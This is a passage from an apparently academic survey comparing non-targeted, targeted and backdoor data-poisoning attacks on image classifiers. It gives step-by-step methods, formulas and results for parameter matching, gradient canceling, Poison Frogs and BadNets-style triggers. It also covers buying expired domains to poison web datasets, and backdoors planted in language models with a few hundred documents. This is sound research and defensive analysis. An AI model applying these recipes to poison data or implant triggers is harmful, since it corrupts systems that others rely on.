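Making the pattern stronger doesn't help this attacker. When 5% of the images are clean, doubling the pattern's strength E from 10 to 20 raises clean accuracy from 93.8% to 96.5%, because the clean images stand out even more.

The calculation assumes unlimited data, so training on only the clean images always gives 97.7% accuracy. In CIFAR-10, altering more images leaves fewer clean ones, which accounts for most of the accuracy loss in the experiments above. Also, the example's pattern never appears in clean images, whereas the features that adversarial poisoning adds appear in clean images of other classes.

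A more important limitation of a linear classifier is that it has to give the pattern one fixed weight. A deep network can use the pattern in images that have it and the photograph in images that don't, so it can fit both kinds and do well on clean test images without unlearning the shortcut. This would explain why, in the tests of Perturbation-Induced Linearization, networks trained on half-perturbed data kept nearly 90% clean accuracy but were unusually sensitive to small changes in the pixels.

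### Steering training towards a bad model

If a reliable pattern loses its effect as soon as clean images are present, an attacker who expects clean images has to allow for them when computing the perturbations. Zhe and Sakuma do this in their parameter matching attack by first choosing a bad model for the victim to end up with, then looking for perturbations that lead training to that model.

The bad model, called the destination model, is trained on the same images as the victim, but the images that the attacker controls have random wrong labels. Since the published labels stay correct, the perturbations have to make a correctly labelled image of a ship change the network's parameters as a ship labelled "frog" would.

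The algorithm trains two copies of a surrogate network side by side, with the owner's stand-ins for the victim's clean images.

1. Take one batch of images to be perturbed and one batch of stand-in clean images.
2. Train the surrogate for one step on the perturbed images with their correct labels, together with the clean batch.
3. Train the destination model for one step on the unperturbed versions with wrong labels, together with the same clean batch.
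4. Adjust the perturbations with several signed-gradient steps that bring the surrogate's parameters closer to the destination model's, clipping δ to the bound after each step. Then take new batches and repeat.

The distance in step 4 is

$$d = \frac{\|\theta^{\text{des}}_{t+1} - \theta_{t+1}\|^2}{\|\theta^{\text{des}}_{t+1} - \theta^{\text{des}}_{t}\|^2}$$

θ denotes the surrogate's parameters, θ^des the destination model's, and t the training step. The numerator is the squared distance between the two models' parameters after the step, and the denominator is the squared distance the destination model's parameters have just moved. Without the denominator, the signal for improving the perturbations would fade as training goes on, because the parameters move less and less. As in DeepConfuse, the program only has to differentiate through one training step.

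Both networks here train on the clean batch with correct labels, which avoids the direct conflict between the attacker's original objective and the victim's training on clean images.

Zhe and Sakuma computed the perturbations on a small three-layer convolutional network, then trained a ResNet-18 on a mixture of altered and clean images. The table gives clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, averaged over ten runs. The ResNet-18 reached 94.2% when all the training data were clean.

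| Perturbation bound | 20% altered | 40% altered | 60% altered | 80% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 93.5 | 92.3 | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| 16/255 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 83.9 | 78.0 |
| 25/255 | 88.4 | 72.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 |

At 25/255, the attack lowers accuracy far more than earlier methods do. Zhe and Sakuma ran six earlier methods at the same bound, and all six left accuracy between 86% and 94% at poison fractions between 40% and 80%, so the larger bound does not by itself explain the result. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 61.0% with 40% of the images altered and to 36.4% with 80%. The attack also transferred to other architectures. With 80% of the images altered, a VGG16 reached 54.8% accuracy and a DenseNet-121 reached 55.5%. The small surrogate usually gave more effective perturbations than a ResNet-18, perhaps because two sets of parameters are easier to bring together when there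 are fewer of them.

The paper gives a single clean accuracy for each dataset and none for training on the clean remainder alone, so the harm has to be estimated from other experiments. The remainder may also have been smaller than the percentages suggest. Zhe and Sakuma split the dataset into the images to perturb, the victim's clean images and the owner's stand-ins, with as many stand-ins as images to perturb. If these parts add up to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the victim had only about 5,600 clean images when 80% were altered. Fowl and colleagues got 82.30% accuracy from 5,000 clean images, so the victim's 60.2% is more than 20 points below what discarding the altered images could have given. Similar estimates put the harm at roughly 20 points when 40% or 60% of the images are altered, and at four or five points when 20% are. The baselines come from networks trained with different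 settings, but the gaps at 40% and above are too large for that to explain.

There is no sign of such harm at the usual bound of 8/255. With 80% of the images poisoned, accuracy is 90.9%, which is higher than either group's result from training on only the remaining 10,000 images.

The attack's success therefore depends on a bound of 25/255, about three times the usual one. A brightness of 120 can then become anything from 95 to 145, and two neighbouring pixels of the same colour can end up 50 steps apart. If every value moves by the full amount, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of 5.4, compared with 1.74 at the usual bound. Zhe and Sakuma describe their perturbations as imperceptible, but this is hard to accept for the larger bound, since Fowl and colleagues reserved "almost imperceptible" for changes of 4/255. Changes of up to a tenth of the brightness range would probably show as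 grain or blotches on a plain wall or a clear sky, though heavy texture would hide them better. Such visible changes might lead a photographer to refuse to publish the pictures, but they may not matter to a saboteur.

Zhe and Sakuma also argue that needing to alter 40% of the training images is not excessive for a data owner. To push the fraction below 40%, a victim would need at least one and a half times as many clean images as the owner published, and someone with that many could do without the owner's data. This argument works for the owner of a rare collection, such as a set of medical scans, but not for a person whose holiday pictures end up among millions of others, because a victim who scrapes them already has the clean images.

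### Added points without a bound

Some attacks lower accuracy with a much smaller share of the data. They add new training points, which can differ from real ones by more than a small perturbation. All the original clean data stay in the training set, so the baseline is the accuracy of a model trained on that data alone, and any drop below it is harm caused by the attack.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) attacked linear text classifiers in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Adding 3% poisoned points raised the test error from 3% to 24% for a spam filter and from 12% to 29% for a film-review classifier. Their attacker chooses both the labels and the contents of the poisoned points, and knows the clean training data, the training procedure and the test set.

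One forerunner of parameter matching starts with "decoy parameters", which do badly on test data but fit the training data well. To find them, the attacker trains a model on the clean data plus copies of test examples with flipped labels. The attacker then looks for poisoned points that make the decoy parameters the best fit to the clean and poisoned data together.

A few points can have this much effect on a linear model because a point far from all the others can shift the decision boundary a lot. That distance also makes a naive attack easy to detect. A defender can discard points that lie far from their class average, have no close neighbours or fit the trained model badly. Koh and colleagues found that such filters defeated all the earlier attacks they tried. Their own attacks evaded the filters by keeping every point within the region the filters allow and placing the points close together,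 so that each has near neighbours. They proved that, when this region is convex, two distinct points, one for each class, are enough for any attack on a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression. The attacker adds many copies of the two points, with a little random noise to evade a search for duplicates.

Deep networks were harder to attack this way. In their 2022 paper, Lu and colleagues added 3% poisoned images to CIFAR-10 and lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 94.95% to 89.41%. Adding 3% mislabeled images instead lowered accuracy by only 0.16 percentage points. They also found that results on small training sets don't reliably predict results on large ones. For two earlier attacks on classifiers that separate the digits 1 and 7, the damage shrank as the training set grew, with the share of poisoned points held at 3%.

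A year later, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, extended the idea of decoy parameters to neural networks. Their attack, gradient canceling, starts by directly changing the parameters of a trained network until it performs badly. The result is the target w. Training tends to stop at w if the gradient of the loss there is zero, so the attacker looks for poisoned points whose gradient cancels that of the clean data:

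$$\min \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\| g_{\text{clean}}(w) + r\, g_{\text{poison}}(w) \big\|^2$$

The two terms are the average gradients at w on the clean and the poisoned data, and r is the number of added points divided by the number of clean points. The attacker starts from copies of clean training images, keeps their labels and changes only the pixels.

Lu and colleagues also proved that some targets are out of reach below a certain r, however strange the added points are. In two-class logistic regression, write t for the label times the score that w gives to a point. The part of that point's gradient that lies along w is

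$$\langle w, g \rangle = \frac{-t}{1+e^{t}} \;\ge\; -0.28$$

At a bad target, the clean data usually pull the parameters back towards smaller values, so ⟨w, g_clean⟩ is positive and the poisoned points have to supply a negative amount of the same size. Each can supply at most 0.28. A point on the correct side of the boundary supplies less and less as it moves further out, because the model already classifies it with confidence, and a point on the wrong side has the opposite effect. The gradients can therefore cancel only if

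$$r \;\ge\; \tau = \frac{\langle w, g_{\text{clean}}(w)\rangle}{0.28}$$

A similar condition is necessary but not sufficient for neural networks. The threshold depends on how confident the target model is and how many errors it makes. Halving all the parameters of the logistic regression target for handwritten digits left its accuracy unchanged but lowered τ from 1.15 to 0.54. With 3% added points, the loss of accuracy rose from 23 to 44 percentage points.

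The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost. At 100%, the attacker adds one poisoned data point for every clean one, so half of the combined data is poisoned.

| Victim and dataset | Clean accuracy | 3% added | 10% added | 100% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 |
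| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65% | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 |

For the ResNet-18, raising the poisoning fraction from 3% to 100% lowers accuracy by only 4.6 more points, partly because the attack aims for a target model that is only 21.69 points less accurate than the clean one. With τ at 1.29, reaching the target exactly would take more poisoned points than clean ones, but 3% already does more than half of the damage.

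Gradient canceling lowers the accuracy of a ResNet-18 to about 81% by adding 3% poisoned images, whereas parameter matching at its larger bound leaves it at 88.4% after altering 20% of the images. Whether images are added or altered explains little of this difference. When Lu and colleagues replaced clean MNIST images with poisoned ones instead of adding them, the results at 3% hardly changed, with the convolutional network losing 9.62 points instead of 9.55. How far each image may move from a real one matters more. The attacker also knows more in gradient canceling, which uses the victim's own architecture and the clean training data, while parameter matching uses a different surrogate and stand-in images.

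Poisoned points that are free to move far from real images are conspicuous, because some of their pixel values lie outside the range of the clean data and a simple range check would find them. When Lu and colleagues clipped the values to that range on MNIST, the accuracy loss at 3% poisoning fell from 22.79 to 11.28 points for logistic regression and from 9.55 to 5.87 for the convolutional network. Someone who poisons a dataset by uploading pictures usually has to stay within the valid pixel range, because an ordinary image file can't store a brightness below 0 or above 255. In a two-dimensional regression example, Lu and colleagues also found that the poisoned points moved further from the clean data as their number fell.

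### Every image of one class

An attacker can greatly reduce accuracy on one class with small perturbations and a modest poison fraction by altering only images in that class. Huang and colleagues added error-minimizing noise to every "bird" image in CIFAR-10 and left the other nine classes clean. The ResNet-18 trained on this data misclassified almost all clean test images of birds when the noise was class-wise, and the effect was somewhat weaker when it was sample-wise. Accuracy on the other classes stayed about the same.

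The network mislabeled pictures of birds as other classes, but did not mislabel pictures from other classes as birds. This would be expected if it had learned to predict "bird" from the added pattern, since no clean test picture contains that pattern.

The attacker altered every bird image in the training set, 5,000 images or 10% of the total. Birds also make up a tenth of the test set, so if the network gets almost all of them wrong and about 95% of the rest right, overall accuracy falls by nine or ten points. When Huang and colleagues added the same noise to twice as many images chosen at random, accuracy fell by only 0.57 points, because every class still had thousands of clean images.

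Deleting all the bird images would have had much the same effect on accuracy, so the altered images are still useless rather than harmful in the sense used above. Unlike deletion, altering the images leaves the class looking complete to anyone who counts the training images, which is an advantage for a saboteur.

The result also holds for several classes at once and for noise computed on a different dataset. Using patterns computed on ImageNet, Huang and colleagues made aeroplanes, cars, ships and lorries unlearnable together without affecting the six animal classes. In another test, they added perturbed ships from CIFAR-10 to the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset. Early in training, the network recognized up to about 60% of clean ships, perhaps because ships share features with other classes, but it lost this ability by the end.

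This matters most to data owners in face recognition, because each person is a class. Huang and colleagues altered the pictures of 50 people in a dataset of 10,575. The trained network recognized clean pictures of these 50 people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. Fowl and colleagues lowered accuracy on people whose pictures were altered to 8% with permuted adversarial poisoning. Fifty people are less than 0.5% of the identities, so overall accuracy would fall by only about a third of a percentage point, and the operator might not notice.

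This protection depends on the share of a person's own photographs that carry the perturbation. None of the protected people in these experiments had clean pictures in the training set. The results for mixtures suggest that a few dozen clean pictures from a friend's account could restore much of the recognition, though neither group tested this. The protection is also weak against face verification, in which a system compares the features of two photographs to decide whether they show the same person. Huang and colleagues found that verification still worked well for the 50 protected people, though less well than for others, because the network had learned facial features from the 10,525 unprotected people that also applied to protected faces. Verification dropped almost to the level of guessing only when all the training images carried noise.

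### What an outsider can control

These fractions are hard to interpret without an estimate of how much of a dataset an attacker can alter. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured this for ten datasets distributed only as lists of web addresses, with a caption or a name for each image. Anyone training on one of these datasets downloads the images from the original websites. Some of those websites have since closed, and anyone can buy their expired domain names and serve different images at the old addresses.

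An attacker who buys a dead website that hosted some of a dataset's images has almost exactly the powers assumed in non-targeted poisoning with correct labels. The attacker can change those images but can't change their captions or add or remove entries. The changes don't have to be small, and a small perturbation would require a copy of the original picture, which the attacker may have to find in an archive or an earlier download of the dataset.

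In May and August 2022, Carlini and colleagues checked every domain in the ten datasets and counted the images on domains that were for sale. For 60 dollars, they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections with hundreds of millions of captioned images. For 1,000 dollars, they could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were easier to poison because more of their domains had expired. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets adopted checks that let users detect changed files.

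The 0.01% of LAION-400M that 60 dollars buys is about 40,000 images, nearly as many as the whole CIFAR-10 training set, but it is a far smaller share than the attacks use. Parameter matching needs 40% for a large effect, which is thousands of times that share and about 50 times the largest share that 1,000 dollars buys. Even the 3% used in attacks with unrestricted points is almost four times what 1,000 dollars buys at best. A bigger budget would buy more, but only up to the share of images on domains that are for sale. This comparison assumes that results from small labelled datasets carry over to huge captioned ones. If the damage shrinks as training sets grow, as it did for the two attacks on digit classifiers, attackers would need an even larger share.

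An attacker who alters only one class needs far fewer images and could, in principle, get enough of them by buying the domains that host them. In a dataset with 1,000 equally large classes, one class is 0.1% of the images, and Carlini and colleagues note that a buyer can choose domains by the captions of the images they host. But the attack on birds worked because every bird image had been altered. Pictures of one kind of object, or of one celebrity, usually come from many websites, most of which are not for sale, so some clean images would probably remain.

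Those who can alter 40% or more of a training set are therefore mostly insiders, such as platforms, data sellers and publishers of datasets that others download as finished files.

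## How the attack differs from targeted and backdoor poisoning

Non-targeted attackers have to alter a large share of the training images to do real damage, whereas many targeted and backdoor attacks succeed with about 1%. Most of this difference arises because the attackers want the trained network to do different things.

### Three objectives

As before, θ(δ) stands for the parameters that the victim's network ends up with after training on the altered data. The three attackers then have these goals:

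$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Non-targeted:}\quad & \max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \ell\big(f(x;\theta(\delta)),\,y\big)\\
\text{Targeted:}\quad & \min_{\delta}\; \ell\big(f(z;\theta(\delta)),\,y'\big)\\
\text{Backdoor:}\quad & \min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(f(x+\Delta;\theta(\delta)),\,y'\big)+\ell\big(f(x;\theta(\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

In the targeted line, z is one test image, such as a photograph of an aeroplane, and y′ is the wrong label the attacker wants for it. There is no average because only this one prediction matters. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form and adds that all other predictions should stay the same.

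In the backdoor line, Δ is the trigger. A patch that overwrites pixels also fits this notation if Δ may depend on the image. The first term is low when images with the trigger get the label y′, and the second is low when ordinary images get their correct labels. An attacker who can also change labels searches over both the labels and δ.

A non-targeted attacker wants to raise the classifier's loss on ordinary images, while a backdoor attacker wants to keep it low. The victim's training on clean images lowers this loss, which achieves part of the backdoor attacker's goal and counteracts the non-targeted attack.

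### A patch with changed labels

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the best-known backdoor attack on image classifiers. A customer pays someone else to train a network, and a dishonest trainer can deliver one that does very well on the customer's validation images but misclassifies inputs that the trainer chooses. The paper's first example is a classifier for handwritten digits.

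An attacker who controls only some of the data can plant the same kind of backdoor. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, did this with MNIST and with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing:

1. Pick 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images at random, leaving out class 0.
2. Put a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner of each.
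3. Change the label of each of these images to 0.
4. Train a classifier on the altered and clean images together.
5. Put the same square on test images from the other classes, and count how many the classifier assigns to class 0.

The attack success rate is the share counted in step 5. For comparison, Khan and Abusaqer also ran a simple non-targeted attack that gave some training images random wrong labels without changing their pixels. The table shows the results for logistic regression on MNIST.

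| Training data | Clean test accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.05% | – |
| 5% with random wrong labels | 87.65% | – |
| 20% with random wrong labels | 83.00% | – |
| 5% with the square, labelled 0 | 90.10% | 98.56% |
| 20% with the square, labelled 0 | 89.80% | 98.84% |

The backdoor's success rate was between 96.67% and 100% across both datasets and three kinds of classifier. Clean accuracy fell by no more than 1.2 points, except in one condition where a linear support vector machine lost 3.3 points. None of these classifiers was a deep network, and a white square in a normally black corner is about as easy as a trigger can be.

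In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested three deep architectures pretrained on ImageNet. They added triggers to about 2% of the images in a flower dataset, or about 1% of those in CIFAR-10, and changed the labels of those images. The attack's success rate varied a lot with the architecture and the trigger, but it exceeded 60% for several combinations. The choice of trigger had very little effect on validation accuracy.

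### One image in the wrong class

A targeted attacker doesn't add anything at test time, so the training data alone have to change the prediction for the chosen image. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, did this with a correctly labelled image whose features collide with those of the target. They first considered a victim who takes a pretrained network, freezes it and trains only a new last layer. Let F(x) be the list of numbers that the frozen layers pass to the last layer. If the attacker wants a certain picture of a fish, z, to come out as "dog", the attack runs as follows:

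1. Choose an ordinary picture of a dog, b, as the base.
2. Look for an image x that resembles the dog in its pixels and the fish in its features:

$$\min_x\; \|F(x)-F(z)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

3. To do so, alternate between a gradient step that brings F(x) closer to F(z) and a step that moves the pixels part of the way back towards b.
4. Put the result in the training data with the label "dog", which any human annotator would also give it.

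When the victim trains the last layer, x has to end up on the "dog" side of the decision boundary. The fish z has almost the same features as x, so it usually ends up there too.

Shafahi and colleagues tried this on 1,099 test images of dogs and fish, training a new last layer each time on 1,800 clean images and one poisoned image. All 1,099 attacks succeeded, and overall accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The attack also succeeded every time when each colour value could change by at most 2 on the 0–255 scale. The victim was unusually easy to attack because its last layer had 2,048 features and only 1,801 images to fit, so it could always fit the poisoned image, whatever that image's features were.

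One poisoned image was not enough when the victim trained all the layers. In an experiment with a poisoned frog and a target aeroplane, the early layers changed so that the frog again had the features of a frog, while the aeroplane kept its own. Shafahi and colleagues therefore used 50 poisoned images made from different bases and blended the target faintly into each one. With 30% of the target mixed in, about 60% of attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded in getting a bird classified as a dog. Fifty images are only 0.1% of the training set, but blending can change an image far more than the usual bound allows. At 30%, a pixel with a brightness of 100 in the base and 200 in the target becomes 130, a change of 30 steps.

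These results also depend on the training procedure. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) reproduced the feature-collision attack with a 92% success rate on a small network. The rate fell to 51% when training included random flips and crops, which most people use. Some of the poisoned images were also visibly distorted, including an unrecognizable cat.

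### Matching the gradient of a wrong answer

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) presented the first attack to cause targeted misclassification in modern networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet dataset. The attack perturbs only a small fraction of the images, almost imperceptibly. Fowl and colleagues later adapted its gradient method to non-targeted poisoning.

In the targeted version, the attacker wants training to follow the gradient of ℓ(f(z; θ), y′), the loss on the target image z with the wrong label y′. The victim will never compute this gradient because z isn't in the training set, so the attacker perturbs correctly labelled training images until the gradient of their ordinary loss points in nearly the same direction. A training step that improves the fit to those images then also makes the network more likely to give z the label y′.

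Xu and colleagues measured how well gradient matching works on CIFAR-10 when the attacker knows the clean data, the architecture and the training procedure. They took 100 test images of aeroplanes and tried to make networks misclassify each one as each of the nine other classes, for a total of 900 attacks. For each attack, they altered 1% of the training images and trained eight networks from scratch. On average, 78.94% of attempts succeeded, but success varied widely between attacks. 58.67% of the attacks worked on all eight networks, while 17.44% worked on fewer than 40% of them.

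Much of the variation in success rate depends on how consistently networks trained on clean data classify the target image correctly. Xu and colleagues trained 100 such networks and recorded how often they classified each test image correctly during training. For images the networks consistently got right, the attack's success rate was as low as 47.28% for some of the chosen labels, compared with 93.83% for images they often got wrong.

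A non-targeted attacker faces the same resistance on all test images at once, including the easy ones. Fowl and colleagues' gradient alignment attack altered every training image and still left accuracy at about 50%.

### The three attacks compared

| | Non-targeted, small perturbations | Targeted | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs affected | Ordinary inputs in general | One or a few chosen inputs | Any input with the trigger |
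| Action needed at test time | None | None, but the chosen input has to turn up | Adding the trigger |
| Clean test accuracy | Low, if the attack works | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Share of training images altered | Often 100%; at least 40% for large harm beyond the loss of the images | About 0.1% to 1% | About 1% to 20% |
| Label changes | None | None in clean-label attacks | Usual in patch attacks; none in clean-label versions |
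| Measure of success | Drop in clean test accuracy | Share of chosen inputs that get the chosen label | Share of triggered inputs that get the chosen label |
| Does an ordinary validation check reveal it? | Yes, if the validation images are clean | Hardly ever, since it adds one error among thousands | No, unless validation images carry the trigger |

Experimenters chose the shares in the table, and some attacks may work with smaller ones. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn against comparing attacks by percentage alone, because an attack's success can depend strongly on the size of the dataset even when the percentage stays the same. The entries for non-targeted attacks apply to an attacker who wants to affect every class. Ruining a single class takes a smaller share of the data and is harder to notice.

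### Adding the pattern at test time

Non-targeted and backdoor attackers can both teach a network to associate an added pattern with a label, but they use the association differently. A backdoor attacker adds the pattern to an input at test time. The association only has to outweigh the image's real content when the pattern is present, and the network can classify ordinary images as accurately as an unpoisoned one. A non-targeted attacker relies on the pattern being absent at test time. Its absence reduces accuracy only if the network depends on the pattern so heavily that it cannot classify images without it, and clean training images prevent this dependence.

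The earlier two-feature example of partial poisoning can show both effects in one classifier. With the pattern in 90% of the training images, the non-targeted attack fails, because the classifier still gets 96.6% of clean test images right, compared with 97.7% after training on clean data. But adding the pattern of class −1 to clean test images of class +1 lowers b by 10. Since the weight on b is 0.9, the average score falls from 4 to −5, and the classifier gets 98.9% of these images wrong. With the pattern in 80% of the training images, clean accuracy is 97.4%, and adding the wrong pattern still causes errors on 63% of the images.

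The required fraction is high in this example because every label is correct. The real content predicts the labels nearly as well as the pattern does, so using the pattern does little to improve a linear classifier's fit once many images lack it. If an attacker changes the labels of the altered images, their content no longer matches their labels, and the trigger is the only feature that predicts those labels. Far fewer altered images can then be enough.

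### How few images a backdoor needs

Experiments with language models suggest that a backdoor can require poisoning only a tiny share of the training data. Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant simple backdoors in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models were trained on much more text. These experiments didn't measure how many poisoned images an attack on a classifier would need, but they prompted a theoretical study of the trade-off between the poison fraction and the strength of the trigger.

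In that study, Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, analysed a model simple enough to solve exactly. There are two equally common classes, each a normally distributed cloud of points. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, the source class, shifts these points in a fixed direction and gives them the other class's label. The shift is the trigger. The classifier is a single artificial neuron:

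$$f(x)=w^\top x+\frac{\beta}{2}\,(u^\top x)^2+c$$

Its sign gives the predicted class, and least squares determines w, β and c. Seddik and Seddik compare a linear version, in which β is zero, with a feature-learning version. In the latter, the neuron's output also depends on the square of one feature, u·x, and the direction u is adapted to the poisoned data. Adapting u represents how deep networks form new internal features during training.

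Let S be the distance from the centre of either class to the boundary between them, in standard deviations, so that the clean accuracy without poisoning is Φ(S). Let A be the size of the shift, also in standard deviations. If the trigger's direction has nothing to do with the difference between the classes, the attack success rate for small π is approximately

$$\text{linear: }\;\Phi\!\left(-S+\frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{\pi A^2}{\pi A^2+2}\right)\qquad \text{feature learning: }\;\Phi\!\left(-S+\frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{\pi A^4}{\pi A^4+4}\right)$$

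The effect depends on A twice, once through training and once through the trigger at test time. In the linear version, training gives the trigger's direction a weight proportional to πA, and the trigger shifts a test point by A along that direction, so the effect on the score is proportional to πA². In the feature-learning version, training gives the squared feature a weight proportional to πA², and the feature's response to the trigger is proportional to A², so the effect is proportional to πA⁴.

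To keep the effect constant as the poison fraction π shrinks, the attacker must strengthen the trigger in proportion to π^(−1/2) in the linear version, but only π^(−1/4) with feature learning. By these formulas, if S = 1.5, which gives a clean accuracy of 93.3%, a 90% success rate with a poison fraction of 1% requires a trigger of about 25 standard deviations in the linear version and about 6 with feature learning. At a fraction of 0.01%, the required strengths rise to about 250 and 19.

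The attack hardly affects clean accuracy in either version. Relabelling some source images moves the boundary slightly in favour of the other class. To first order in π, the source class loses as much accuracy as the other class gains, so the total, which a non-targeted attacker needs to change, changes only in proportion to π². At S = 1.5 and π = 1%, the source class loses about 0.3 percentage points and the other class gains about the same.

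Seddik and Seddik also tested the theory on pairs of image classes from MNIST (3 and 8), Fashion-MNIST (pullovers and coats) and CIFAR-10 (ships and birds). The table gives the attack success rate for a trigger of strength 3, measured here as the Euclidean length of the added pattern. π is a share of the source class only, so a value of 1% means the attacker alters 0.5% of the whole training set.

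| Data | Version | π = 1% | π = 2% | π = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Feature learning | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST | Linear | 28% | 44% | 82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Feature learning | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear | 10% | 18% | 61% |
| CIFAR-10 | Feature learning | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Linear | 28% | 52% | 93% |

Clean accuracy stayed within one percentage point as the poison fraction rose from 1% to 5%. With feature learning, it was 97% on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and about 71% on CIFAR-10.

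These results are weaker evidence about photographs than the dataset names suggest, because the training points were random samples from normal distributions with the same averages and covariances as the image classes and had none of the finer structure of real pictures. The clean accuracies also don't fit the theory well. On MNIST, accuracy was 97% with feature learning and 85% for the linear version, although the theory predicts the same value for both. In a separate test, a normally trained neural network needed a weaker trigger at every poison fraction than one whose internal features stayed almost fixed. This supports the general conclusion, but not the exact exponents for deep networks.

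The paper's explanation of one of its formulas also appears to be wrong. A is the length of the added pattern divided by the standard deviation of the images in that direction, so the attacker needs a longer pattern to reach the same A in a direction where the images already vary a lot. This makes sense, since a classifier can't easily tell a trigger from natural variation. The paper instead describes triggers in such directions as easier for the attacker.

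### When clean data strengthen a backdoor

Adding clean data can make a backdoor work better. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., November 2026) reports poisoned datasets that had little effect alone but planted a backdoor once clean data of the same kind were added. Most of the experiments used language models, but one used images.

Clarke and colleagues first trained a small, fully connected network on correctly labelled MNIST digits. They then trained it further on 500 poisoned digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the bottom right corner and the label 7, along with 2,000 correctly labelled digits from the classes 5, 6, 8 and 9. They tested whether the patch would also make the network classify a 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7, even though none of the poisoned images came from those classes. This happened for only 9.8% of those test digits. After they added 9,000 clean digits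 from 0 to 4 with correct labels, the figure rose to 60.5%.

The likely reason is that every digit from 0 to 4 in the poisoned data has both the patch and the label 7, so the network can learn to associate either the patch or the digits' shapes with that label. Adding clean digits from 0 to 4 rules out the shapes and leaves the patch. A control experiment supports this explanation. Adding the same number of correctly labelled digits from 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the extra data help only if they include digits from 0 to 4 without the patch.

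Clarke and colleagues describe the mechanism with a regression model that has one input for the task and one for the trigger. The share of the unwanted behaviour that the model shows in response to the trigger is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to change the model's response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The constant c is assumed to be much larger than a, so without clean data the model learns to associate the behaviour with the task. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 well-matched clean examples.

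This resembles one of the language experiments. A model trained on 5,000 lists of numbers, written by a copy of itself instructed to answer in German, never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists added, it answered in German for 72% of prompts containing the trigger, the name "Michael". Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration, so the similar numbers aren't a test of the formula.

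The image result is narrower than the headline finding. On test digits from 0 to 4, the patch almost always produced a 7 whether or not the training data included the clean digits. The clean data extended an existing backdoor to four more classes. In most backdoor attacks on image classifiers, at least 80% of the training data are clean from the start, so the contrast between clean and poisoned examples is already present. In the language experiments, too much clean data weakened the effect again, once poisoned examples averaged fewer than one per training batch. The experiments did not include photographs, deep image classifiers or faint perturbations.

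After the clean digits were added, the network classified at most 0.3% of the unpatched test digits from the classes 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7s. The same contrast that ties the wrong label to the patch keeps the network accurate when the patch is missing, so the finding doesn't suggest that clean data could make a failing non-targeted attack work.

It also matters when the clean data is used. Clarke and colleagues mixed clean images with the poisoned ones, whereas Truong and colleagues first trained on poisoned data and then continued training on a smaller, entirely clean set. This second round greatly weakened the backdoors without lowering accuracy, although one architecture still gave the attacker's label to almost 20% of images with a black square.

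### Small perturbations in all three attacks

Faint perturbations and correct labels don't distinguish non-targeted poisoning from targeted or backdoor poisoning. Poison Frogs and gradient matching, which are targeted attacks, also make small changes to correctly labelled images. So do some backdoor attacks, though others use visible patches and wrong labels.

The clean-label backdoor attack, which Schwarzschild and colleagues tested, begins with the same calculation as adversarial poisoning. The attacker then adds a small patch to each perturbed image and keeps the label. In this attack, the perturbation makes the real content of the image harder to use, so the network relies more on the patch to predict the label. With 500 such images, or 1% of CIFAR-10, and a perturbation bound of 16/255, the attack succeeded 86% of the time. Someone who saw one of these images before the patch was added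 could not tell whether it was meant for a backdoor or for lowering accuracy in general.

In the hidden-trigger attack, the training images don't contain the trigger. The attacker perturbs images of one class so that their features match those of images from another class that carry the trigger patch. The victim learns to give these features the label of the perturbed images, so it gives the same label to a patched image at test time. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured a success rate of 69% with 800 images, but as low as 18% when the victim was a ResNet-18. Every attack they tested became weaker at the usual bound of 8/255, so keeping perturbations small limits backdoor and targeted attackers as well.

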